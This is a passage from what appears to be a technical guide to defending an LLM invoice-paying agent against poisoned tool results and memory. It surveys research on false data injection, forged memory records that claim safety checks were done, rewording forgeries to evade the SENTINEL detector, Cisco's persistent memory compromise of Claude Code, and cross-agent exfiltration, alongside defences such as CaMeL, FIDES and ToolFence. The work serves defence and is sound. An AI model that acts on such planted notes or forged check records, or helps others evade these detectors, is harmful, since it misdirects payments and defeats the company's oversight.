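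Withholding is still reasonable when a mistake would have serious consequences. Zhang, Wan and colleagues found that persistently misleading results can leave an agent worse off than no results. When the tools worked, an average of 84.9% of answers were correct with or without SilentGuard. Dip and colleagues estimate that if a quarter of calls were faulty, agents using SilentGuard would answer 67% of questions, with 3.3% of those answers wrong, while unprotected agents would answer 90%, with 24.6% wrong.

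The researchers also had the harness repair failed counts by recalculating them another way. On familiar faults, agents then gave correct answers in 57.3% of runs and wrong ones in 3.0%. The method was much less reliable on six new types of fault, which the researchers tested without a model. It returned 102 wrong counts in 216 tasks and marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified. SilentGuard released 53 wrong counts in the same tasks, compared with 132 when the harness made no checks. The reduction to 1.7% therefore applies to faults that the count check can detect.

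Tao and Yin's results also suggest that retrying is a better response when a fault is temporary. On ToolMaze faults that affected only the first call, sending every call twice produced a 60.4% success rate, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. But the retries also repeated bookings, payments and messages an average of 2.36 times per run. The invoice agent's harness can safely repeat a register lookup, but it should never repeat a payment to check whether the bank gives the same reply.

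The researchers tested agents on nine real APIs using documentation with one filter name wrong, and the open models answered incorrectly in 89.8% of runs. SilentGuard reduced this to 21.3% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. A simpler check, used alone, compared requests against the published list of parameters and reduced wrong answers to 21.0%. The harness rejected the wrong filter name, and the agent could then correct its request. This check failed completely when the filter name was right but the documentation gave the wrong date format.

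The count identity can also fail when records have missing values, because they may count as neither B nor "not B", or when totals change between queries in a live database. When the tools were faulty, the agent took an average of 18.9 seconds per task with SilentGuard and 9.2 seconds without it, although the checks themselves required no calls to a language model.

The more serious problem for the invoice agent is that many lookups have no exact invariant to check. Dip and colleagues examined the documentation of 13 APIs and found that all 43 search and list operations allowed an exact check, but only 5 of 16 single-record lookups did. A request for one supplier's account number is a single-record lookup. The harness could check that unrelated suppliers do not share an account, which would expose an attacker who returned the same number for everyone, but not one who changed one supplier's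 number to an account that no other supplier used.

### When false data is consistent

SilentGuard's main results concern faults, not attackers. Unlike a fault, an attacker who controls a tool can deliberately keep its false answers consistent. In the catalogue example, the attacker could report 60 records that meet both conditions, 60 that meet only A, and 120 that meet A. The first number is twice the true count, but the identity holds because the first two numbers add up to the third. Dip and colleagues built an API that returned consistent false counts like these, and their full check caught at most 2.8% of them. Choosing at random which conditions to check did not help.

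Similarly, comparing separate readings can't detect an attack that shifts them all by the same amount. Suppose two meters measure the same quantity and read 100 and 102. The best estimate is 101, and each reading is 1 away from it. If an attacker adds 20 to both, the estimate becomes 121, but each reading is still 1 away. If the attacker adds 20 to only the first reading, the estimate becomes 111 and each reading is 9 away, which could trigger an alarm.

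Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved a general version of this result. Grid operators use many meter readings to estimate the state of the network. In the simplified linear model that the researchers studied,

z = Hx + e

where z is the list of readings, x is the state of the grid, H describes how the readings depend on that state, and e is measurement error. The operator calculates the best estimate, x̂, and checks how far the readings are from what it predicts. This difference, z − Hx̂, is the residual, and a large residual triggers an alarm.

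An attacker who wants to change the estimate by c can add Hc to the readings. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The attack leaves the residual unchanged, so the alarm does not go off, however large the error c is. The two meters are the simplest case, in which the attacker adds the same amount to both readings.

In simulations of a test network with 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed to control only 10 to change one estimated quantity by a chosen amount. But the attacker also had to know the network's configuration, and an attacker limited to certain meters might find no combination of false readings that left the residual unchanged. Protecting some meters can therefore make an undetectable attack impossible.

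In the same way, the company needs at least one source of account numbers that an attacker cannot change along with the register. For example, an employee could confirm a new account number by calling the supplier on a phone number from the original contract. A phone number on the new invoice would not be independent, because anyone who forged the invoice could have chosen it.

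## Protecting and repairing stored memory

Suppose an employee confirms a supplier's new account number by phone and the invoice agent saves it. The company still has to prevent a later email from replacing that number, and repair the damage if one does. Ordinary file permissions help little, because the agent needs permission to write to its own memory and an attacker can trick it into using that permission. A separate program that decides which notes to accept into memory, along with backups that the agent cannot access, gives the company better protection.

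### Why file permissions cannot separate true notes from false ones

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an operating system can protect the files that shape an agent's later behaviour. These files, called self-state, hold the agent's memory, standing instructions and settings. In the threat model, the attacker has no direct access to the machine but has already misled the agent, for example through hidden instructions in a document. The agent then alters its own files under its own account.

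An operating system can easily block a write by the wrong program or to a forbidden file. But when the invoice agent saves a false account number, the same program adds a line to the same file as when it saves a true one. Chen and colleagues express the problem as an overlap between two sets of changes. For a file R, let A(R) be the changes an attacker could cause and L(R) the legitimate ones. Let π_O(x) be what a given control or detector receives about a change x, such as the account, the file and the kind of operation. The overlap exists if

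∃ a ∈ A(R), ∃ ℓ ∈ L(R): π_O(a) = π_O(ℓ)

At least one harmful change and one legitimate change give the control the same information, so a rule that uses only that information must allow both or refuse both. A control that also received the note's source might be able to tell them apart.

The researchers tried five ways of protecting a memory file on Linux against six ways of altering it.

| Control | Alterations blocked | Alterations still possible |
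|---|---|---|
| Read-only file owned by the agent | Overwriting, appending, truncating | Replacing the file, deleting it, restoring write permission and then overwriting |
| Read-only file owned by the administrator | Overwriting, appending, truncating, restoring write permission | Replacing the file, deleting it |
| Immutable flag, which forbids all changes to the file | All six | None |
| AppArmor, which restricts a program's access | All six | None |
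| Landlock, which also restricts a program's access | All six | None |

Read-only files were vulnerable because the agent could still write to the folder that contained them. The three complete controls also blocked an update that the operator had approved. They would suit a file that the agent never needs to change, such as a payment rule, but they would stop the invoice agent from remembering a new supplier.

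### Detectors that mostly notice change

Chen and colleagues also tested whether software on the host could recognise a harmful change after it happened. In 35 of their 55 attack runs, hostile text led the model to alter its files. In the other 20, they made the change directly under the agent's account. They compared these with 60 ordinary runs, 32 of which changed self-state.

| Detector | What it looks for | Attacks flagged, of those it could judge | Ordinary runs flagged |
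|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Changed files | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Events that match rules about self-state files | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of requests to the operating system | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | Unusual links between programs and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Statistical model, all workloads together | Unusual size or timing of a write | 19 of 23 | 10 of 60 |
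| Statistical model, one per workload | The same | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| Logistic regression | Learned differences in size, timing and context | 15 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| CART, a decision tree | The same | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |
| FIGS, a set of small decision trees | The same | 13 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE flagged every ordinary run that changed self-state and no ordinary run that didn't, so it was detecting changes rather than attacks. STIDE flagged almost every run, including 26 of the 28 ordinary runs that changed nothing. The more selective methods needed a write of measurable size, and only 23 of the 55 attacks included one. CART detected 15 attacks, or 27% of the total.

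The false alarm rates are rough because the 60 ordinary runs came from 20 scenarios, each repeated three times. All the tests used one small agent modelled on OpenClaw. Still, the pattern held across very different detectors, and the overlap condition gives a reason to expect it elsewhere.

Better monitoring of the host would not remove the problem. In all 21 attack runs and all 21 matching clean runs, the researchers could identify the altered file and trace the change to the agent. That information is useful to an investigator, but it was the same in both groups, so the researchers could not use it to tell them apart.

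### Backups that the agent cannot reach

When an attack corrupted only the agent's files, backups restored them exactly, whether the backups belonged to the agent's account or to a protected one. When the attack also destroyed every backup within the agent's reach, only the protected backups survived. In another test, protected backups repaired all eight kinds of corruption that Chen and colleagues tried.

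The researchers chose which backup to restore, a choice that is much harder in a real case. A recent backup may already contain the false note, while an older one lacks the true notes that the agent has saved since. In 236 ordinary sessions, the median session changed one part of the agent's self-state. The average ranged from 0.15 parts per session for coding to 2.09 for system operations, so how much an agent loses by going back to an older backup depends heavily on its work.

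*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) offers a finer choice of restore points by saving a version of the whole memory at every write. A user can describe the version to restore in ordinary language, and the system searches for it. By contrast, the rewind feature in Google's Agent Development Kit restores one session but not the information kept for the user across sessions. ChronoMem keeps its versions in a database, which would need the same protection from the agent as any other backup.

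If the invoice agent saved a false account number on 3 March and the company found it on 20 March, restoring the version from 2 March would also erase 17 days of genuine notes. The company could instead compare the old version with the current one and review the entries that changed.

### A procedure for accepting and keeping notes

Chen and colleagues suggest treating each update to self-state as a separate security decision, for example by sending it through a trusted "update broker". They did not build one, but other researchers have built and tested several of the parts. For the invoice agent, the procedure would have five steps:

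1. Separate facts from rules, so that "this email gives a new account number" never becomes "pay this account" without approval.
2. Record where each entry came from, including the message, the time and any earlier notes it draws on.
3. Send each proposed update to a component that the agent cannot alter, and have that component accept it, reject it or ask a person.
4. Log each retrieval with the version of the note and the action that followed.
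5. Keep earlier versions under an account that the agent cannot use.

*SAFE-Mem* (2026) shows how to separate facts from rules. In its example, Alice asks an assistant to summarise a review of password managers. The review contains a hidden claim that her team has approved a product called LockNest, and three weeks later the assistant recommends LockNest because of that claim. To prevent this, SAFE-Mem labels each claim with the authority of its source. Alice can set rules for her team, but a web page can only describe things, so the supposed approval never counts as a rule. The review is still a valid source for its own contents.

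*When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) describes how an agent that condenses a conversation into notes can turn an unendorsed claim into an apparent decision. For example, "The supplier says its account has changed" might become "The supplier's account has changed". *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites work showing that a claim can also lose its link to an untrusted source when a trusted tool repeats it. A summary should therefore inherit the restrictions of its least trusted source. *MemLineage* (2026) applies a similar rule. It records which entries the model derived from which others, and blocks a sensitive action if the supporting notes depend too strongly on outside content.

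*SuperLocalMemory* (2026) keeps a short record of each note's source: which agent created the note, how it arrived, how far the system trusted that agent at the time, and every later change. An investigator who finds one false note can then isolate everything else from the same agent.

A signature protects this record from someone who edits the files directly. In *SMSR* (2026), a server with a secret key signs the content, session and time of every legitimate entry, and the agent ignores entries without a valid signature. A valid signature does not guarantee that the entry is true, just as it does not for a signed tool result.

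The approving component should be ordinary software or a person where possible. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) tested the simpler approach of telling the model that writes the memory to "only record permissions that an authorized approver has actually granted". This reduced unauthorised actions in procurement and finance but increased them in cybersecurity, where the memory often failed to store a new list of permissions, which left an old permission active. The invoice agent's approving component should therefore mark the old account number as disputed whenever it holds or fails to store a change.

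*MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) checks each memory update with a fixed rule outside the model. Every word of the new value must appear, in the same order, in the passage the update cites as its source. In a test, the rule accepted all 60 correct updates and rejected all 179 altered ones. But the researchers had created the altered updates by inserting negations, reordering words or substituting words from elsewhere, which are the kinds of change the rule is designed to catch. The rule would also reject a correct paraphrase and accept a thief's account number copied exactly from a forged email.

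MemTxn resolves conflicts between accepted notes by choosing the latest. In one test question, about the citizenship of the French film director Cédric Klapisch, an earlier note gives France and a later one Malaysia, so the rule selects Malaysia. This rule is reasonable for facts that change often, but it would favour an attacker who claims that a supplier has changed banks. For bank details, the last account number a person confirmed should take priority over the newest one.

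### SENTINEL and forged records of past checks

A false memory can also be about the agent's own work. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) planted records stating that an agent had already completed a safety check. Other forged records cited the earlier ones as precedent, so the records supported one another. None of the records contained an instruction to skip the check. The attacker needed write access to the memory, perhaps through a compromised plugin, and could label the records as the agent's own.

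The researchers' defence, SENTINEL, first screens records for suspicious words and sources. It then uses five signals to give a forgery score to any record that resembles the agent's reasoning. The signals include a claim to more past runs than the memory contains and a high density of stock phrases such as "established pattern".

| Task | Model | Attack success without a defence | Attack success with SENTINEL |
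|---|---|---|---|
| Importing medical records | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | 100% for each | 0% for each |
| Answering questions | GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 6% |
| Shopping | GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 0% |

SENTINEL also accepted all 326 genuine records in a separate test. On the medical task with GPT-4o-mini, the forgery score alone stopped every attack, and removing it brought the attack success rate back to 100%.

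These results do not hold against an attacker who knows how SENTINEL works. Karamchandani and colleagues took the stock phrases from their own forgeries, and they acknowledge that SENTINEL gave no significant protection against records reworded to avoid its signals. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, confirmed this with their own copy of SENTINEL's forgery score. Reworded forgeries succeeded about as often with the defence as without it, at 98% to 100% for two GPT-4o models and 44% for Llama 3.1 8B.

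Rahman and Kim also found that SENTINEL stopped agents from using 33% to 50% of genuine records of completed checks. This differs from the perfect result on 326 records because the two tests used different wording. Rahman and Kim wrote genuine records in three styles, and SENTINEL rejected the style that resembled an audit log, so the 33% reflects the mix of styles in their test. The rate for a real agent would depend on how it writes its notes.

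Their alternative relies on a separate log of the safety checks the harness has run, instead of the wording of memory. Only trusted code can write to this log. Each entry includes an authentication code, computed with a secret key from that entry and the one before it, so tampering can be detected. When the agent proposes to skip a check, the harness looks for a matching entry and runs the check if there is none. In the tests, this blocked every forged record and never refused a skip that the log supported. A defence based on signatures let through 99% to 100% of the reworded forgeries against the GPT-4o models, because the compromised plugin was authorised to write to memory and its records had valid signatures.

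The method protects only the decisions that developers connect to the log, and an entry stays valid indefinitely unless they set an expiry date. Entries also need precise wording. In the invoice agent's log, an entry should name both the supplier and the account number. If it recorded only that staff had confirmed "the supplier's bank details", a confirmation from January would also cover a thief's account number in June.

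### When a retrieval leaves a usable log

To find every decision that a false note affected, the company needs to know when the agent retrieved it. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, studied when an agent's tool-call log contains this information. If the agent has to call a memory tool, the call appears in the log. In all 289 successful attacks that depended on such a tool, the agent retrieved something from memory before sending data out.

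If the harness inserts memories into the context automatically, the tool log doesn't record the retrieval. An investigator could see a payment the agent made but not the memory that prompted it. Developers can fix this by having the harness record each insertion as a separate event, which existing monitoring standards support.

Even a complete retrieval log cannot identify an attack by itself, because agents also consult memory before legitimate actions. In Leong's tests, between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless runs showed the same pattern as an attack. If one run in 100 were an attack, at most 3.85% of alarms would be genuine. An extra check on recipients flagged all 129 legitimate business emails to outside addresses. Leong recommended the pattern as a first filter in an earlier version of the paper but has since withdrawn that recommendation. The log is mainly useful for tracing damage after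 someone has found a false note.

### Repair after a false memory

Sometimes the company knows only that a payment was wrong and has to find the note responsible. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) replays the harmful task several times, leaving out a different retrieved note each time. If the harm disappears, the missing note is a likely cause. The system also looks for notes that contradict others on similar subjects. Removing the most suspicious notes reduced the MINJA attack's success rate with GPT-4o from 70% to zero on one task and from 83.3% to zero on another. Deleting the same number of notes at random did not help.

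The replay can miss a false fact that the agent has saved twice, because removing either copy leaves the other. Searching the invoice agent's whole memory for the wrong account number would be a simple way to find exact copies.

Deleting a false note from an agent's memory does not undo what followed from it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with a note somebody has already identified as false and follows recorded links to the claims, plans, actions and later notes that depended on it. The system keeps anything with independent support, deactivates the rest, and reruns the steps that affect the final answer. The researchers compared it with other repair methods in 150 cases involving shopping, travel and customer support.

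The table includes the share of all cases in which the correction lasted, which is the share corrected multiplied by the share of corrected cases that did not fail when the agent received the same request again.

| Repair | Answer corrected | Corrected answers that failed again | Correction lasted | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the retrieved notes | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 4.1 |
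| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 4.0 |
| Ask a language model what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Trace the links and rerun selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| Trace the links and rerun all repeatable steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |

The researchers' main method corrected the most answers at first, but asking a language model produced more lasting corrections. Rerunning all the repeatable steps worked best, but needed about four times as many model calls. The extra calls would usually be worth making to avoid a second wrong payment, as long as the rerun works out what the agent should have done without sending any payment again.

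These tests provide little evidence about cleaning up notes that the agent derived from a false one, because 141 of the 143 such notes had independent support and the system did not deactivate any. The method also depends on records that many agents may not keep. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, concludes that recovery requires links between evidence, tools, memory and actions.

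Repairing the memory cannot recover money. The company would have to list every payment that used the false note, ask the bank to recall what it can, and pay the suppliers who are still owed. It should also check the accounting records and any reports that repeated the false information.

### Repair after code execution: the Claude Code case

In April 2026, Cisco published *Identifying and remediating a persistent memory compromise in Claude Code*, an account of an attack that its researchers had developed. A user asks the coding agent to set up a project, and the agent offers to install the packages it needs. When the user approves, one package runs the attacker's code during installation. That code makes three changes:

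- It overwrites the agent's memory file for every project.
- It changes the global settings so that a program adds text to the model's context before every prompt.
- It edits the user's command-line settings so that memory loading turns back on each time Claude Code starts.

The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of these memory files into the system prompt, the standing instructions with the highest authority. When the researchers asked the compromised agent where to store a secret key, it recommended putting the key directly in a shared source file and gave no security warning. The changes survived new sessions and restarts.

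OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* calls the attack MemoryTrap. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an interview with the Cisco researcher Idan Habler, says it can spread to other users and to subagents. Cisco's own account demonstrates spread across projects and sessions on one machine, and mentions spread to teammates only as a possibility.

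Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in Claude Code version 2.1.50. This gives false notes less authority but does not prevent a malicious package from writing them. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the user's account on the machine, including scripts that run under it, and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install. The company that runs the agent therefore has to protect the stored notes itself.

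Correcting the memory files would not have repaired this compromise, because the altered settings would still have added the attacker's text before every prompt. The installed code could also have changed other files, so repairing only the known alterations is unsafe. The company should rebuild the machine from trusted copies and replace every credential the code could have read.

Credentials need replacing after a compromise, as well as machines. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) relays a report of a separate incident in which attackers stole credentials through a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner, used them to enter Cisco's development environment, and copied more than 300 private code repositories.

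| | After a false memory | After code execution on the host |
|---|---|---|
| What to stop | Actions that depend on the suspect note | The agent and every tool on the machine |
| What to examine | The note's source, its retrievals and the decisions that followed | Everything the attacker's account could read or change, including memory and settings |
| Which records to rely on | The agent's logs, if they cover retrieval | Copies that reached another machine before the break-in |
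| What to replace | The note and anything that depended on it without other support | The machine, its software and its credentials |
| What may remain | Wrong payments and messages | Wrong payments and messages, and stolen data |

Repair after code execution may include all the work in the middle column, because the attacker could have planted false notes. That work is also harder after a break-in, because the host's records of sources and retrievals are no longer reliable. If the company has no protected copy from before the break-in, it may have to check each stored account number against signed contracts or call the suppliers one by one.

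## Limiting what a misled agent can do

Checks on tool results and memory will miss some false information, so the invoice agent will sometimes act on it. The company can limit the harm with software that restricts what the agent may do and which sources may supply payment details. These restrictions can hold even when an attacker has fooled the model. They also stop some legitimate work. In tests of five designs, the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell by 2 to 34 percentage points.

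### Why a sandbox does not stop a payment

An attacker's program usually needs files or connections that the original software did not, so a sandbox can stop it. But when a misled agent pays a thief, the harness sends the bank a well-formed request over the company's payment connection, and blocking that connection would also block every genuine payment.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message. The paper therefore recommends also checking each tool call, including where its data came from.

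### What each control can limit

The table applies six controls to the invoice agent.

| Control | False fact | Injected instruction | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | No protection | Little, because the agent can still use its authorised tools | Strong, if the sandbox has no credentials or network access |
| Least privilege | Cannot remove the right to pay | Blocks actions the agent never needs, such as editing the register | Limits what the program's account can reach |
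| Separate credentials | No protection | Little, because the agent can still request a payment | The program finds no bank credential to steal, but may still submit requests |
| Tracking of data sources | Blocks an account number from a forbidden source, but not a false one from a trusted source | Strong, if the rules cover the action | Fails if the program controls the tracking software |
| Approval | Helps if the person checks an independent source | Helps if the person can see that the action is unexpected | Helps if another machine collects and enforces the approval |
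| Spending limits | Cap the loss | Cap the loss | Cap the loss if the bank enforces them |

Least privilege means giving each component only the access its task requires. The invoice agent needs to read the supplier register but not edit it, so the company should give it read-only access. A hidden instruction then cannot make the agent plant a false account number there. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that limits enforced outside the model lowered task success on AgentDojo by 8.6 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the security test, the researchers inserted malicious tool calls directly into the agent's run, so the result did not depend on whether an attacker could fool the model.

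Keeping credentials in a separate program protects against an attacker who controls the agent's software. In *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), only this program, the executor, can access outside services. The agent proposes a complete request, and a policy engine approves exactly that request. The executor then recalculates a keyed fingerprint of the request and refuses to act if anything, such as the recipient, has changed since approval, or if the approval is too old or has already been used.

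On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, SecureClaw reduced attack success from 31.5% to 0.6%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 70.1% to 60.8%. Ma and Schmid do not claim that every approved action is what the user meant. If the original request contains a false account number and the policy permits the transfer, the executor will send the money to that account.

Spending limits work whatever caused the bad payment, but a monthly limit does little against diverted payments, because the company would have spent the money anyway. A limit per account is more useful. In the earlier estimate of losses, a false account in memory received 20 payments of 4,000 euros before anyone noticed. If the bank allowed only 8,000 euros to any new account until an employee had confirmed it, the loss would be 8,000 euros instead of 80,000. An attacker could spread the money over several accounts,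 so the company would also need a limit on the total paid to unconfirmed accounts.

### How a label follows a value

Tracking data sources, which researchers call information-flow control, attaches a label to each value and keeps it attached as the agent works. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a design from Microsoft. Applied to the invoice agent, the method has five steps:

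1. When a tool returns a result, the harness labels each field. The account number in the register is trusted (T), and everything in an invoice is untrusted (U).
2. The harness stores untrusted values under placeholder names. The model that chooses the tool calls can pass a placeholder to a tool without reading the value behind it.
3. If the agent needs something from untrusted text, such as the amount due, a second model with no tools extracts it. The extracted value is also untrusted.
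4. A value derived from several sources takes the label of the least trusted one. In symbols, T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U, where ⊔ combines two labels.
5. Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with the rule for that tool and either runs the call or blocks it.

A label can be more detailed than "trusted" or "untrusted" and list everyone who could have written a value. A value derived from others then gets the union of their lists. The company could fill in these lists from the second column of its threat model.

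Sometimes the agent has to know something about untrusted text before choosing its next step. Costa and colleagues allow the second model to return a yes or no, and a rule can accept that answer because it carries only one bit of information. A forged invoice could cause a false "yes" when the model is asked whether payment is due, but the answer could not contain an account number or an instruction.

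### A forged bank account under three rules

Suppose a thief sends an invoice in a real supplier's name but with the thief's own account number. The finance staff have asked the agent to pay the supplier the amount on the invoice, so the agent has to make a payment call with an account and an amount. The decision to make the call is trusted because it follows from the staff's request. In the table, L means an item's label.

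| Rule for a payment | Account taken from the forged invoice | Account taken from the register, amount from an honest invoice |
|---|---|---|
| L(call) = T | Pays the thief | Pays the supplier |
| L(call) ⊔ L(account) ⊔ L(amount) = T | Blocks the payment | Also blocks the payment, because the amount is untrusted |
| L(call) ⊔ L(account) = T | Blocks the payment | Pays the supplier |

The last rule is the useful one for this company. Costa and colleagues suggest a similar rule for messages, which requires a trusted recipient but allows untrusted text. For sending money, however, they tested the first rule in the table, which ignores the labels of the account and the amount. So although no attacks succeeded, their tests don't show that this version would stop a forged account number.

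Even the last rule cannot check the amount. The staff asked the agent to pay the invoiced amount, so an untrusted number has to reach the bank. If someone changes 400 euros to 4,000, the labels are the same as on a correct invoice. The money would still go to the registered supplier, so an outside thief would gain nothing, but a dishonest supplier could. The company would need to check the invoice against another source, such as the purchase order, to catch the change.

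If the staff instead ask the agent to pay a new supplier using the account number on the invoice, they have also authorised the invoice as the source of that number. The rule must then either allow the number or block a payment that the staff requested. A false entry in the register is no easier to stop, because the register's values are labelled as trusted. Costa and colleagues' threat model also treats results from a corporate database as trusted.

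### CaMeL and FIDES

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025, and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. One model reads only the user's request and trusted information such as tool descriptions, then writes a short program for the whole task. For an invoice, the program might extract the amount, look up the account and request the payment. A second model, which has no tools, handles the untrusted text. A special interpreter runs the program and records the source of each value.

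Text hidden in the invoice cannot add a step to this program, but it can still influence which existing branch runs and supply a false value. CaMeL has separate policies to restrict values, but Peters-Gill and colleagues switched them off because any choice would have been arbitrary. Their results therefore measure only protection against new steps.

Average attack success across five models fell from 12.9% to 0.2% on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

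All the attacks that still succeeded exploited the handover between agents. In one demonstration, a database agent returned applicants' details that contained a hidden instruction. A coordinating agent put a summary of the details into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the details to an outsider. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the data lost its label when it became part of the request. Sending the data through a separate channel, with its label, reduced attack success to zero. If the invoice agent hands payments to a second agent, it should pass the account number the same way.

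FIDES queries the model after each tool result instead of planning the whole task in advance, and it hides any value that is less trusted than what the model has already read. With GPT-4o, an ordinary agent fell for 152 attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, FIDES without its rules fell for 21, and FIDES with its rules fell for none. Costa and colleagues had labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company has no list of future attacks, so its labels will probably have gaps.

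The ordinary agent completed 98.8% of banking tasks, and FIDES with its rules completed 52.5%. Averaged over the benchmark's four settings, the completion rate fell from 84% to 50%. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model at the time, completed 61% under the same rules. Both CaMeL and FIDES assume that tool descriptions can be trusted.

### Designs that allow for hostile tools

SPA, which Girrens and Wang released in August 2026, extends labels to memory. When the agent saves a value, it saves the label too, so an account number saved from Monday's invoice is still labeled untrusted on Tuesday. The planning model writes one complete plan per request, and ordinary software checks every flow of data in the plan before any tool runs. If the plan fails, the model does not get a second try, so an attacker cannot use the rejections to find a plan that passes.

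SPA sets one minimum level of trust for each tool, so a single untrusted argument blocks a call. It also labels conditions. If the plan is to pay only when the invoice is overdue, the payment depends on untrusted text even if the account and amount do not. On AgentDojo with GPT-5.4-nano, the label check reduced attack success from 0.4% to zero, while ordinary task success fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. Planning in advance had already stopped nearly all the attacks, so the check could add little protection on this benchmark. AgentDojo mostly tests injected instructions, and the check would mainly help against false values.

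With the check, attacks succeeded in 0.2% of runs in tests with several requests in a row, or about two of 949. The benchmark counted two runs as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that these tests only weakly cover attacks that wait in memory.

SPA allows for tools that lie in their descriptions or results, but it relies on the company to set each tool's trust level correctly.

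*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses a language model to turn the user's request into a list of permissions before the agent reads any outside content. Each permission names a tool, limits how many times it can be used, and requires each sensitive argument either to match a value in the request exactly or to come from a named source. Fixed software then checks every call against the list. If the agent needs a step that isn't on the list, a separate model can grant it.

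In one example, a user asks the agent to pay the recipient named in a particular bill. A message from elsewhere proposes the same payment to a different account, and ToolFence blocks it because the account did not come from the bill. If the bill were forged, the payment would go through because the account number would come from the permitted source. Li and colleagues also found five cases in which ToolFence allowed an unauthorised payment because the user's request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's.

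On a benchmark that included poisoned memories, adding argument checks to the rest of the system reduced attack success with Llama 3.3 70B from 24.0% to 5.1%. In a set of proposed banking actions, limiting how many times a permission could be used reduced the share of unauthorised actions that ToolFence accepted from 45.2% to 6.0%. The researchers had added actions that reused an exhausted permission, so the size of that reduction reflects their choice of test cases. A single-use permission could stop the invoice agent from paying twice after a false report that the first payment had failed, as long as the software did not restore the permission because of that report.

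VIGIL, from January 2026, concentrates on malicious tools. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, built a benchmark called SIREN with 959 attacks of five types:

- A tool's description contains a false mandatory rule.
- The description invents a step that the agent must take first.
- The description makes attractive false claims about the tool's features.
- A tool's result tells the agent what to do next.
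- An error message recommends a malicious backup tool.

VIGIL derives limits from the user's request and rewrites tool descriptions to remove commands. The agent then considers several possible plans without carrying them out, and a language model approves only those that stay within the limits and serve the request. Attack success fell from 73.8% to 8.1% with Qwen3-max and from 58.9% to 12.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

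VIGIL was weakest against attractive false claims, which succeeded in 24.0% of cases with Qwen3-max and 38.0% with Gemini. These attacks resemble false facts more closely than the others because they contain no instruction that a defense could remove. SIREN does not test plausible false values, such as a changed account number.

CaMeL's protection depends heavily on its assumption that tool descriptions are honest. In Lin and colleagues' tests, no attack through ordinary data succeeded against it, but attacks through tools succeeded 25.3% of the time with Qwen3-max and 27.8% with Gemini.

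### What the rules cost in useful work

The table compares each design with an agent that lacks it, except that SPA's baseline is SPA without the label check. Li and colleagues ran the tests in both the CaMeL and ToolFence rows, so those two rows are directly comparable. The other rows differ in their models, attacks or benchmarks.

| Design | Test | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | What has to be honest |
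|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 43.1% | Tool descriptions |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 152 attacks → 0 | 84% → 50% | Tool descriptions and sources labelled as trusted |
| SPA | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4-nano | 0.4% → 0% | 53.0% → 29.0% | The company's settings and sources labelled as trusted |
| ToolFence | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | The reviewed list of tools and each permitted source |
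| VIGIL | SIREN, Qwen3-max | 73.8% → 8.1% | 79.6% → 74.5% | The user's request, but not the tools |

These losses support the objection that secure agents are much less useful, and stricter policies can make the losses larger. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 tasks (37.5%) with its policies switched on. Monitoring by a language model can reduce usefulness just as much. In one comparison by Ahad and colleagues, a monitor reduced attack success from 16% to zero but also reduced task success from 60% to 28%.

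FIDES fails some tasks by design. Many of the banking tasks it failed ask the agent to read a file and follow whatever instructions it contains. Injections work the same way, so an agent that obeys unknown text can't be safe from them. Other failures happened because the model used placeholders incorrectly, and the results for stronger models suggest that these failures will become less common.

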